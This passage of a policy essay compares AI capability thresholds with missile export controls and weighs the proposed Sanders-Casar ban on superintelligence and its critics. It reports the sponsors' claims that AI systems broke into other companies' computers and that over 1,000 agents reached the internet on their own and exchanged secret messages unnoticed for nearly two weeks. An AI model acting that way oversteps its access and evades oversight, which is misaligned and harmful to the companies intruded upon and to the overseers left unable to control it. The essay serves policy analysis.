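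Developers already use their own capability thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". While testing Astra before release, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and AISI believes its own results support that rating.

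A company can sensibly add precautions when it cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous ability. A criminal law with the same standard would punish developers for abilities that nobody had demonstrated. Requiring proof of the ability would instead let a developer proceed whenever the tests were too weak to find it. The MTCR partly avoids this choice because export officials can refuse a licence without convicting anyone. A licensing system for AI could similarly require the developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

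Another difference is that an export official can examine a missile before it leaves the country, while testers can assess a model's abilities only once the developer has at least partly trained it. A ban on developing certain abilities would therefore often take effect only after a model had acquired them. Training compute has an advantage as a measure because a government can require approval for a large run before it begins. Tests during training would help, although a developer can still add abilities later through fine-tuning and tools.

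### The dispute over the superintelligence bill

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by ability, without a compute threshold. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would cover a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Developers would also have to stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department issues safety rules, and would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems.

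The most disputed part of the bill covers less capable systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

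Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two abilities on the bill's list. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer could therefore be prosecuted for an ability it did not mean to create if it ignored signs that the model might have it.

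The sponsors could answer that they mean to cover today's most advanced models, because those models have already caused harm. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' computers. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. All three companies had earlier promised to pause or stop development in certain dangerous circumstances, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to act on that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

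This is a reasonable case for regulating the leading models, but it doesn't fully justify the bill's wording. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But an ordinary chatbot can deceive people if a user asks for a convincing lie, so a ban on that capacity, read literally, would reach far beyond the few companies whose models worry the sponsors. The MTCR's broad test also covers harmless rockets, but governments can approve exceptions, whereas the precursor clause, as Reason describes it, is an outright ban.

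The words "could lead to" add a difficulty that the missile threshold doesn't have. Judging whether a trait could lead to superintelligence requires a forecast about future research, on which experts disagree, while a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres depends only on the missile. The list of six traits narrows the question, but a court would still have to decide how much help counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

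Some people who share the sponsors' concerns also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but he opposes making the ban permanent and unilateral in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present course.

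In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would remove most of the list, but the bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. The existing bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. Reason also reports a possible measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. That figure measures a company's progress over many months, so it could help a regulator decide when to intervene, but not which model to ban.
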